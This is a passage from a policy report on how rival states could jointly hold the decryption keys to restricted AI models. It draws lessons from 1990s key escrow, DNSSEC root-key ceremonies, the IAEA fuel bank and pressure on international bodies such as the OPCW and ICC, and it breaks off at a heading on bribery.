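4. Bob computes 10⁷, which is also 14, and decrypts the message.
5. If either country's police intercept the message and have a warrant, their own third party can compute 10⁷ in the same way.

With numbers of realistic size, an eavesdropper who saw only the public values could not feasibly find the key.

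This is a one-of-two quorum, so a second country adds another place from which the key can leak. Bob would also have to trust the French third party, which could read, without a British warrant, whatever its clients sent him.

The shared secret is a single point of failure too, because anyone who obtains it can derive the receiving keys for all traffic between the two third parties' clients. Giving each pair of third parties its own secret limits the damage but requires many more secrets. One third party in each of the 29 countries then in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, would require 406 secrets, and ten in each country would require 41,905. Each user would also need a different receiving key for each third party whose clients wrote to them.

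In *The GCHQ Protocol and Its Problems* (1997), Ross Anderson and Michael Roe criticised a related design that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had developed for official e-mail. They argued that the design made compromised keys hard to replace and worked badly for organisations whose structure changed. A treaty body would need to replace compromised keys easily and handle changes in its structure, since its keys might have to last for years and its members could change.

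### David Aaron's mission

President Clinton made David Aaron, the US ambassador to the OECD, a special envoy for cryptography in late 1996. The US State Department's *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996) contains his instructions. Aaron was to promote "a global key recovery architecture" and get other governments to accept that they needed access to keys or decrypted data across borders. He was also to keep in mind the "continued strong presence of U.S. firms in overseas markets" for encryption.

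Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK)'s *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting* describes the planned system. Users would deposit a copy of their key with a private company in the United States or abroad. A foreign company would qualify only if both its own government and the United States accepted it. If another government had a lawful reason to read data whose key was in the United States, the United States expected to send that government the decrypted data. The United States would therefore have decrypted the data itself and learned what the other government was investigating.

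The US team admitted in the same presentation that it was "not in a position to mandate key recovery" at home. It relied on the market instead, and was offering two years of relaxed export controls to companies that committed to key recovery products. Other governments were thus considering a system that Americans did not have to use.

The British were receptive. After a meeting on 20 December 1996, a US cable described the two countries' approaches as "actively compatible". Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), a campaign group, published these papers in 1999 and argued that Washington had closely coordinated British policy, although the Cabinet Office had just written of "remarkably little co-ordination" between countries. The papers show close contact, but they are weaker evidence that Britain took its policy from Washington, since the US team also asked for British views and said it could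 learn from British analysis.

In January 1997 Aaron told a conference in San Francisco that US allies supported lawful access and key recovery. According to Reuters' *U.S. Encryption Envoy Seeks Industry Cooperation* (1997), Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who had followed the OECD talks, said the talks had shown no such broad support.

### What the OECD agreed to

The United States had started those talks. Stewart Baker, the former NSA lawyer, called the experts' meeting of December 1995 "the brainchild of U.S. policymakers" in a *Summary report on the OECD ad hoc meeting of experts on cryptography*. According to the OECD's *Report on Background and Issues of Cryptography Policy*, an expert group approved a US proposal to draft guidelines in February 1996, and more than 100 delegates attended each of the four drafting meetings. The Cato Institute's *US Governments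 Encryption Policy Dodge* suggested that the United States had a domestic motive, since Congress would find escrow harder to reject if other governments had already accepted it.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy*, adopted on 27 March 1997, did not endorse the US plan. Its central sentence on access leaves the choice to each government: "National cryptography policies may allow lawful access to plaintext, or cryptographic keys". A later sentence adds that the principle does not imply that governments "should, or should not," pass laws allowing such access. The guidelines state that key management systems "could provide a basis for a possible solution" and that access across borders "may be achieved" through cooperation between governments. However, they create no procedure for that cooperation, and the guidelines as a whole are subject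 to national law.

Rotenberg said that the members had "explicitly rejected" the US proposal. That goes further than the text, which allows countries to adopt key escrow or do without it. Baker, who was on the US delegation, told Markoff that the United States had done better at "raising consciousness" than at getting an endorsement (*U.S. Rebuffed in Global Proposal For Eavesdropping on the Internet*, 1997). Britain and France had backed the proposal, while Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland had policies that favoured privacy. Japan seemed to be moving towards the US position. In Germany, the Interior Ministry wanted some restrictions on encryption, but the Justice and Economics Ministries did not.

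The delegates did agree on some rules for countries that chose to allow access. Governments should publish the conditions, each access should be recorded so that it can be audited, and whoever obtains a key should be liable for misusing it. A treaty on AI models could adopt all three. But the guidelines do not apply to information that governments protect "in the national interest", so no state had to consider giving anyone access to its own secrets.

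The compromise has lasted. The OECD's *Conclusion of the Fifth Review of the 1997 Recommendation* (2024) reports that its digital policy committee found no need to revise the guidelines, the same conclusion reached in all four earlier reviews. The next review is due in 2027.

### Europe's objections and its own schemes

In October 1997, the European Commission warned more bluntly that any system for access to keys creates new ways to break in, could weaken data protection and might scare people away from electronic commerce. Andrews found that European officials also conceded privately that several countries did not want to accept a system that might let American companies dominate the next generation of security products. The German government also feared improper US access to German users' data.

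The laws also conflicted. Cukier reported that Ulrich Sandl, responsible for cryptography at the German Economics Ministry, saw "a real prospect" that products based on the US policy would violate European privacy law. William Reinsch of the US Commerce Department replied to the Commission that companies wanted key recovery for their own records. That was partly true, but a company can keep its own spare keys without involving a foreign government.

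It is hard to tell how much each objection mattered, because privacy and commercial interest were both reasons to oppose key escrow. German companies were already profiting from the US export restrictions. US companies could not export web browsers with strong encryption, and Markoff describes a two-year-old firm, Brokat, whose popular product added it to American browsers.

France, which had supported the United States, did not want American key holders either. A 1996 law let people use strong encryption if they deposited their keys with a government-approved body. The Wall Street Journal's *French Proposal On Encryption Irks Businesses And EC* (1997) reported draft rules under which French nationals would have to hold most of that body's capital or votes. Under such rules, a French company could not satisfy both governments with a single American key holder. The European Commission wanted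 encryption products to move freely within the European market, which would be difficult if each member state insisted on its own nationals as key holders.

In January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that France would abolish the requirement. He said that the 1996 law severely restricted encryption without enabling the authorities to fight crime effectively.

The British government published its plan in March 1997, as a consultation on licensing trusted third parties. Companies that offered encryption services to the public would need a licence, and would have to give up clients' keys when the authorities presented a warrant. Markoff had described an earlier draft as allowing private use only of licensed cryptography. Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK) complained that the paper ignored four years of similar US proposals and did not examine whether blanket escrow endangered civil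 liberties.

A new government took office that May and gradually backed away from key escrow. The Electronic Communications Act 2000 gave ministers no power to make anyone deposit a key with a third party. Another law that year let the authorities demand keys or decrypted data directly from whoever had them, so the British state could still get access to encrypted data without a standing collection of everyone's keys. By then escrow had few defenders abroad. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), the Electronic Privacy Information Center's survey of national policies, summarized one finding as "Little Support for Key Escrow/Key Recovery".

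### Which obstacles would recur between states guarding AI models?

Some of these objections concerned surveillance of citizens and would mostly not apply to keys for AI models. A key that decrypts a laboratory's model file does not decrypt anyone's private messages, so privacy law would have little bearing on it unless the custodian also inspected what users asked the model.

Mutual distrust would be harder to deal with than in the 1990s. The National Research Council's second arrangement, in which each country holds its own people's keys, suited governments that wanted to police their citizens. It would be useless in a treaty meant to restrict the governments themselves, because each could unlock its own models whenever it liked. The other two arrangements and the Royal Holloway protocol let one state act alone, whereas a treaty would need a quorum that no single state could meet.

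Distributed key generation would ease the worry that someone has kept a copy of the master key. But the enclaves that receive data keys come mainly from NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, all American companies, and the enclaves' attestations depend on private keys inside the chips. Another state could ask how it can know that nobody in the United States has a copy of those private keys, as the council asked about escrowed keys.

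National law could interfere, as it did in Europe. A court in a custodian's host state might order the custodian to release a key that the treaty required it to withhold, or forbid a release that the treaty required. The OECD avoided such conflicts by making its guidelines subject to national law, but a custody treaty that did the same would let any party exempt itself by passing a law. Copying the OECD's exemption for national secrets would be just as damaging, since a military's models may be the ones that other states most want to restrict.

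In 1997 the United States asked for access to other countries' data while its own citizens could refuse escrow. The proposer's apparent advantage would matter again if the country proposing custody of AI model keys also made the chips or had the best models. Its proposal might be easier to believe if it offered to lock up its own most capable model first, because it would be giving something up.

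During the Cold War, Western states jointly restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The controls worked better when members agreed that a technology was dangerous in Soviet hands, and worse when they disagreed or when the technology also had civilian uses. The council doubted that a similar group could control encryption, partly because no comparable threat had replaced the Soviet one. By that reasoning, governments might cooperate more readily over AI if they came to fear the same model, although the model would probably have civilian uses that they were reluctant to lose.

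## Which shared custody arrangements already work, and where have they broken down?

Parties that don't fully trust each other already share control of some important things, although governments in the 1990s would not let one another's agents hold keys. People from 17 countries help to guard the key that signs the internet's root directory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a stock of uranium in Kazakhstan. These arrangements are good precedents for the procedures a key custodian would need, but weaker ones for the stakes it would face, because most of their failures can be repaired.

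### The key to the internet's directory

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .org or .jp. Verisign, the US company that maintains the root zone, signs it with working keys that change every three months. A longer-lasting key, the key signing key (KSK), signs the working keys. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, store the public half of the KSK and can use it to check the working keys and the records they sign. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation, keeps the private half and does this work under the name IANA.

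The KSK signs public data and does not unlock a secret. A thief who stole it and could also intercept people's lookups could send them to false websites until resolvers stopped trusting the key. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists an emergency plan for replacing the key if it is lost or stolen. Replacing a key would not help a treaty custodian once a thief had decrypted a model.

ICANN does not use the KSK alone. It recruits outsiders, called trusted community representatives, in three roles:

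| Role | Number of people | What each one holds | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officer | 7 for each of two sites | The key to a deposit box at the site, with a credential such as a smart card inside | 3 of 7, to switch on the device that signs |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 | A smart card with a share of the key that encrypts the backups | 5 of 7, to restore the backups after a disaster |
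| Backup representative | 12 | Nothing | None; they replace people who step down |

The trusted community representatives are mostly volunteer internet engineers, and nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign can become one. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 active officers and share holders, of whom three are American and one is Chinese. None of them represents a government, so the scheme is weak evidence that rival states would share a key.

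### How a signing ceremony works

The officers meet about four times a year, alternating between the two sites, both in the United States. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends IANA the public keys that need signatures, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes. At the ceremony, at least three officers unlock their boxes. Someone inserts the credentials one at a time into a hardware security module, a device that stores the KSK and signs with it. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the officers, the modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering. The officers must stay while the module is on, and the ceremony usually takes three to four hours.

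External auditors attend, and IANA publishes the script, audit logs and photographs. IANA (2026) reported that the audit for the year to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions.

IANA calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case of travel problems, which adds little expense. If each officer independently had a 10% chance of failing to arrive, inviting exactly three would leave the ceremony short 27% of the time, while inviting five would reduce that to under 1%.

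The officers have less control than the three-of-seven rule suggests. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires each site to store everything needed to activate the modules. It also publishes the PIN, 11223344, which is the same for every smart card. Anyone who controlled the building could therefore use the key after breaking open three boxes. The locks and witnesses make secret misuse difficult, but they would not stop a host state willing to act openly. States sharing the key to a model would want to keep their shares outside the building, and preferably outside the country.

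The recovery shares do leave the building, on cards that their holders keep. If every working module failed, five holders would have to bring their cards to a site that stores the encrypted backups. The cards and the backups are useless without each other. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* asks holders to prove each year that they still have their cards, and to attend a ceremony every five years so that staff can test or update them. Holders must also be able to travel in an emergency, with perhaps 48 to 72 hours' notice. A treaty could copy nearly all of this for recovery-only custody, including keeping the shares separate from the encrypted backups.

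A 2008 diagram, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows an alternative to ICANN's arrangement that was also considered, in which several organisations each hold a fragment of the root key and must combine some or all of the fragments to sign. That would have been closer to a treaty among states than the scheme that took effect in 2010, which has a single operator. Ljunggren, Okubo and colleagues (2010) wrote the scheme's first rules, *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator*, to meet requirements from the US Department of Commerce.

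### What has gone wrong with the root key

The COVID-19 pandemic made it hard to bring the officers together. On 7 April 2020 the committee that oversees the key changed its policy so that the operator could sign further ahead. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the ceremony on 23 April covered three quarters instead of one, as did the next, in February 2021. The following ceremony was in October 2021, so the operator held one ceremony between April 2020 and October 2021 when it would normally have held about five.

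ICANN says that attendance was remote-only for a time, so people in the building, presumably staff, must have handled the officers' credentials. This kept the directory working, but it gave the outsiders less control than usual while the operator was departing from its routine. The committee did not add rules on storing the extra signatures, or on which managers had to approve them, until November 2020. The current policy requires Verisign's consent and approval from both organisations' executives before anyone signs so far ahead, but it does not mention the consent of the outside representatives. A treaty would have to settle in advance who may relax the quorum, because an emergency could be used as an excuse to relax it.

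Signing ahead was fairly safe because every signature has its own start and end dates. The policy limits each one to 21 days, and resolvers ignore it outside that period. A decryption key has no such dates, so a custodian that released nine months' worth of permissions to load a model would depend on the enclaves to enforce the time limits.

Replacing the KSK has been harder than using it. The first replacement was due on 11 October 2017, but ICANN delayed it by exactly a year because of confusing signals about whether resolvers were ready. ICANN then signed with the new key for eight years, although the policy bases key strength on an expected five years of use. ICANN generated a successor in April 2023 but abandoned it because moving to new hardware modules required another new key.

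Discarding an unused signing key does little harm. A treaty custodian's master key, however, might protect every restricted model. If the custodian changed its hardware, it would have to re-wrap each model's data key under a new master key before destroying the old devices, and any model it missed could become unreadable.

The latest key, KSK-2024, took over on 11 October 2026. Before the change, ICANN wrote that more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had already adopted the key. Four days after the change, ICANN announced that it had gone as planned. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, adds that ICANN had received reports of affected systems and was still assessing them.

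The known problems with the root zone key change are small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports that one administrator's mail servers, which ran an older version of Ubuntu, could no longer look up signed domains, so e-mails got stuck. Another user's router had only the old key. A hospital could lose access to its model in the same way if its machines did not recognise a treaty custodian's new key.

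The change is not quite over. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists 11 January 2027 for revoking the old key and 22 March for removing it from the root zone. In late April the operator plans to delete the old key and generate the next one, which will use a different signature method. Revocation works for a signing key because resolvers that see the notice stop accepting its signatures. Revoking a stolen decryption key would not stop the thief, who can use it without anyone else accepting it.

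### An election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, ran an election with a voting system called Helios. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, so the association could not read the tally and annulled the election (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*).

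The rule was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or decide the outcome. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Each trustee had generated their own key, so no dealer had a spare copy. That is normally an advantage, but here it made the loss final. Micali had warned about the same weakness in Clipper's two-part keys in 1994.

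Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him for the rerun. According to Turner, writing for the news site DIGIT, the association also adopted a two-of-three rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees.

The new rule exchanges one risk for another. Suppose each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key and, separately, a 1% chance of being willing to collude:

| Rule | Chance of a permanent lock-out | Chance that enough trustees collude |
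|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The old unanimity rule made some sense for an election, because a society can repeat a vote but cannot make a leaked ballot secret again. Losing a model's key could be much more expensive, since the owner might have to train the model from scratch. Unanimity would suit a treaty only if its parties would rather lose the model than risk its release, or if the developer had another way to recover it.

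The trustees could also have decrypted a test message before the vote. This would have shown whether all three keys worked then, but not whether one would go missing later. IANA's annual checks are a better model for a key that has to last for years, because they give the operator time to replace a lost share while enough others remain.

### Uranium that belongs to an international agency

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds a reserve of low-enriched uranium, which is used to make fuel for most nuclear power stations. The reserve is for countries whose supply fails. A country with an assured supply has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for weapons.

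The investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for the bank through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, if the IAEA raised another $100 million. By May 2009 the European Union, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States had given or pledged the $100 million, according to the Arms Control Association (2015). The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered a site.

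Under the host agreement described in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*, the IAEA owns and controls the uranium. Kazakhstan operates the store, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the north-east of the country, and its laws govern safety and security there. According to the agreement's preamble, as translated on zakonpravo.kz, Kazakhstan has also accepted the IAEA's privileges and immunities. Such immunities generally protect an organisation's property from seizure by the host. A key custodian would need at least that protection, as well as protection from court orders to release or withhold a key.

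The IAEA made a separate agreement with Russia so that the uranium could cross Russian territory. A key is much easier to move because it fits in a short message, so no neighbouring state could block its delivery in the same way.

A country that wants uranium from the bank has to meet conditions that include the following:

- The supply to one of its power stations has been disrupted.
- It cannot get the uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means.
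- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA verify all its nuclear material.

Outsiders can check these conditions without guessing the country's intentions, at least if its safeguards inspections are working. A treaty could similarly release a spare key only if, for example, a country's working key has failed, the developer cannot supply another and inspectors have access to the data centre. According to IAEA documents, the bank must not distort the commercial market, and Russia and the United States keep their own reserves. A country that the bank turned away might therefore still find uranium elsewhere, but there may be no substitute for a particular locked model.

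The comparison is weakest on ownership, because a leading AI state would have to surrender control of a secret or a weapon of its own, while Kazakhstan only gave the IAEA a place to store uranium that the agency had acquired. Theft of the uranium is also a smaller immediate danger, because low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb.

Theft from the bank is also easier to notice than theft of a model. The bank consists of sixty large steel cylinders, which the IAEA recertifies so that they stay ready to ship, according to IAEA's *fully stocked and operational*. An inventory would reveal a missing cylinder, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there.

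### Seals on cylinders and on keys

The IAEA also puts seals on containers and equipment in plants that it does not run. An inspector fastens a seal with unique marks across a lid or door, records the marks, and checks at the next visit that the same seal is there and intact. If it isn't, someone may have been in, though the seal does not keep anyone out. Together with cameras and measurements, seals let inspectors leave a plant unattended between visits.

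Seals work for uranium partly because turning diverted material into a weapon takes time, and inspectors may discover the broken seal before the weapon is finished. A file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 21 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. A broken seal on a server that held decrypted weights would probably be evidence of a theft that nobody could reverse.

Seals are more useful on keys that nobody has used yet. IANA transports backup copies of a new KSK in signed and sealed tamper-evident bags with serial numbers. If anyone loses track of a bag in transit, IANA's policy is to treat the key as compromised and not use it. IANA then loses only the effort of generating another. The parties to a treaty could get the same benefit by delivering every share and inspecting every seal before they wrap a model's data key under the new master key.

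### Records that neither side can forge

A custodian would also need to prove what it had done. If one state accused another of loading a forbidden model, both would want a record that the other could not have faked. Gustavus Simmons worked on a similar problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab. Under a test-ban treaty, a monitoring state might place instruments in a host state. The monitoring state would fear that the host had altered the readings, and the host would fear that the monitoring state had invented a violation.

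Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, presented a solution after nearly two decades of development at Sandia. It chains together two or more authentication channels, so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. In modern terms, it would work roughly like this:

1. An instrument records a tremor of magnitude 4.1.
2. The host's signing device signs the reading, and so does the monitor's. A third state can add a device of its own.
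3. Everyone can read the data, and anyone with the public keys can check every signature.

If the host wanted to change a reading from 4.1 to 2.0, it could sign the false reading but could not produce the monitor's signature. The monitor could not invent a tremor without the host's signature. The host also could not disown an embarrassing record by publishing its own private key and claiming that someone else had forged the record, because a forger would have needed the other keys too. Simmons concludes that an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to work together, and that none of the data has to be kept secret from any of them.

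That last property makes the scheme unsuitable for protecting a model's key, which must stay secret, but the scheme would suit the custodian's log of releases. If every state signed each entry, neither the custodian nor any one state could later rewrite the log. States could also ask for more than one signature on the evidence from a data centre, instead of relying only on keys that American companies put into their chips.

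More signatures would not correct a false reading, though. Simmons assumes that the instrument reports accurately and that cheats can tamper only with its data. The attack that forges AMD's attestation reports breaks the equivalent assumption for enclaves, so every state's device would sign the false evidence. A false seismic reading might hide a nuclear test or start a dispute, but governments could still look for other evidence. With a forged attestation report, a custodian might send out the key before anyone discovered the forgery.

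Treaty monitoring did adopt authentication of this general kind. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods when many states share the data, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* reports that stations in the test ban's monitoring network must authenticate their data to be certified. Another Sandia paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, warned that the network's international data centre might be a single point of failure, a problem that signatures do not solve. A key custodian could reduce that risk for its log by sending each signed entry to every party immediately, so that governments could still check the record if the custodian's copy disappeared.

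## How could key custodians be coerced, bribed or infiltrated?

A log that every state signs would be hard to falsify, but it would not show that someone had threatened the custodian's director before a release, or that a spy agency had designed the hardware. No custodian of AI model keys exists yet, so the best evidence is what governments and criminals have done to other international bodies, neutral companies and people who hold valuable keys.

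An attacker might want a custodian to hand over a key that the treaty requires it to withhold (a forced release). The attacker might instead want the custodian to withhold a key from an approved user (a forced refusal), so that a rival's hospitals or laboratories cannot run their model.

### Pressure on leaders

José Bustani, a Brazilian, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban. The member states renewed his appointment by acclamation in May 2000. Less than two years later, the US representative asked him to resign.

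The fullest account of what followed is *Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes between international bodies and their staff. The United States accused Bustani of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. Bustani later said the United States opposed him because he had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons convention, which would have led to inspections that weakened the case for war.

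When Bustani refused to resign, the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, well short of the required two thirds of all members, while five voted against and 18 abstained. The United States then called a special session of the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) called it one of the "most traumatic episodes in arms control history".

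Fewer than half of the 98 states that took part in the second vote supported the dismissal, and under the Council's rule it would have failed again. States could avoid offending anyone by abstaining, and the abstentions let the motion pass. With key shares, by contrast, a holder who does nothing has in effect refused. A treaty could therefore protect its keys with a strict quorum and still let a minority of its members replace the person who runs the custodian. Whoever holds that post would probably hire the officers who handle the shares, and might be able to change the policy on releases.

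Money may also have played a part. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States, a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, had threatened to withhold its payments if he stayed. The judges did not rule on the alleged threat because they found his dismissal unlawful on other grounds, but they wrote that the member states had "felt bound" to act at the insistent request of the United States.

The OPCW argued that the Administrative Tribunal had no jurisdiction because Bustani's dismissal was a political decision. The tribunal disagreed. It reasoned that if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Only grave misconduct might justify an early dismissal, and only after a hearing before an independent body. Bustani, who had not asked for his job back, received the pay he would have earned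 until May 2005 and 50,000 euros in moral damages.

The ruling came in July 2003, almost 15 months after the dismissal. In that time, a compliant successor at a key custodian could have released any number of keys, and compensating the old director would not get them back. A treaty could require a hearing before a dismissal takes effect and freeze all new releases in the meantime. That would make it harder to force a release, but a state that wanted to block releases could then do so by making any accusation against the director.

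A government can also press officials directly, without winning any vote. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) explains that the court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, whatever the suspect's nationality. The United States has not joined the court and rejects this claim over its own citizens. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. The United States has since sanctioned the deputy prosecutors and several judges. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026).

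Khan, the International Criminal Court prosecutor sanctioned by the United States, lost access to his bank accounts in the United Kingdom, his home country (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). The British government had not sanctioned him, and the United Kingdom is a member of the court. An officer who holds a key share could be just as exposed, even if their own government supports them. Three of the court's judges are suing the US government to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*, but a lawsuit may take longer than an official can manage without a bank.

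### Pressure through the host state or suppliers

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records of these messages to search for terrorists' payments. It could bypass Belgium because SWIFT kept a copy of its traffic at an operating centre in the United States. The programme stayed secret until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006. SWIFT later opened a centre in Switzerland so that it could keep messages between European banks out of the United States, and in 2010 the European Union and the United States agreed on terms for access.

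The forced release of data in this case worked because a complete copy was within one country's jurisdiction. A backup of a custodian's master key would create the same vulnerability. If each site held only one share of the key, a subpoena to that site would yield nothing useful by itself, but a court might still order local officers to take part in a release and forbid them to tell anyone. Devices that work only after every party has received notice would guard against a secret release.

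A custodian could also be coerced through its suppliers. In May 2025 Quell reported, citing ICC staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. *Life under sanctions* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped the account. Microsoft told the Danish press that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection" of the official, and had never suspended its services to the court itself.

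Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in February 2026, when he told the British parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end the service (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Martin Wrigley, a member of parliament, objected that Khan would have had no reason to give up the account. Milward answered that the court can switch its own users on and off.

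Milward may be right about who made the decision, but the decision could still have been coerced. Three months before the email story, Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) warned that an American company serving a sanctioned person risked severe civil and criminal penalties. A court that depended on Microsoft for most of its software had good reason to give up one account. A key custodian might likewise stop serving a hospital to protect its contract with a cloud company, and its log would record an ordinary refusal.

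The court has tried to reduce its dependence. Heise's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* reported that the court had decided to switch to openDesk, office software from a company owned by the German government. By September 2026 it no longer used Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). But choosing suppliers outside the United States may not be enough. That month, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), in the Russian trade press, reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the court for fear of US sanctions.

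On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Lee and Quell (2026) reported in *'Piece by piece'* that the measures cut it off from the dollar and from American financial services and technology companies, and give US businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us".

The Netherlands, as host state, has taken the court's side. It has also refused a Russian request to extradite nine of the court's officials, according to The Hague Insider's *US sanctions against ICC to take effect in six months* (2026). Two rival powers have tried to pressure the court within a few weeks, and the host has resisted both. But the Dutch government cannot supply dollars or order an American company to keep working for the court.

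The European Union could use its blocking statute to forbid European companies to comply with the sanctions. Reboul urged the European Commission to do so before the US licence for winding down business expires (*The Clock Is Ticking*, 2026). Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort in November (EconoTimes, *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*, 2026). The scholar Benjamin Thorne told Anderson (*US sanctions*, 2026) that the US administration may see the court as an "institutional pilot", which suggests that other international bodies could be next.

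Sanctions of this kind are better suited to making a custodian refuse requests than release keys. They can stop a custodian from paying its staff or repairing its machines, but they cannot extract a share from a sealed device. A coercer could still offer to lift the sanctions in exchange for a key. A custodian that only kept spare keys in safes could probably survive for months without its suppliers, but one that had to approve every loading of a model could not.

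### Infiltration

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. It needed specialists and equipment that only a few governments had, so those governments lent it much of its staff. In 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, partly through equipment installed in the UN's monitoring system without the UN's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission that employed its inspectors directly.

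A key custodian would have difficulty recruiting experts whose loyalty it could be sure of. The people best able to judge whether an enclave is secure have often worked for chip companies or intelligence agencies, many of them in the countries that a treaty would restrict. Even if the custodian employed them directly and was their only employer, they might have other loyalties. Infiltration could also damage the treaty even if nothing were stolen, because a government that wanted to leave could cite the spies as its reason.

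Staff rotation is only a partial safeguard, because it limits how long a recruited agent keeps access but creates more chances to place one. If a custodian replaced its nine share officers every two years, an agent would lose access after two years at most. Over a decade, however, the custodian would make 45 appointments instead of nine.

An attacker can also compromise the custodians' equipment. Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened its machines to read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Later in 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had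 known about the arrangement since 1993.

Swiss neutrality made Crypto AG more attractive to customers, and so more useful to the CIA, although the Soviet Union and China never bought its machines. Key custodians could be exposed in a similar way. If nine states kept their key shares in nine capitals but bought their devices from the same neutral company, anyone who had tampered with the design could read all nine shares.

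Aarne and Petrie suggest a remedy for AI chips that could also work for key-storage devices. Two rival blocs would each design and make a security processor to the same specification, and everything would have to pass through both. If the outputs differed, the device would lock. The processors might sit inside several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Other countries could then trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Aarne and Petrie accept that duplication would cost more, and describe an increase from 5% to 10% of a chip's price as tolerable.

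Forcing the device to release a key would be hard, since a backdoor in one processor would not open the other. A bloc could more easily block a release by building its processor to disagree at a moment of its choosing, which would lock its rival's machines. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in a cheaper arrangement, in which each bloc makes the protections for the other's chips. They think this could work for the enclosure but not for the processor, since hidden flaws in the processor's licensing mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

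Each bloc would also station a representative at the factories, and factory staff would undergo background checks for links to intelligence agencies. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, much more closely. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the probability that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With ten compromised devices, it would be 1%. Sampling is thus much better at catching an attempt to evade limits on training, which takes many chips, than an attempt to steal a model, for which one device may be enough.

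### Bribery and deception

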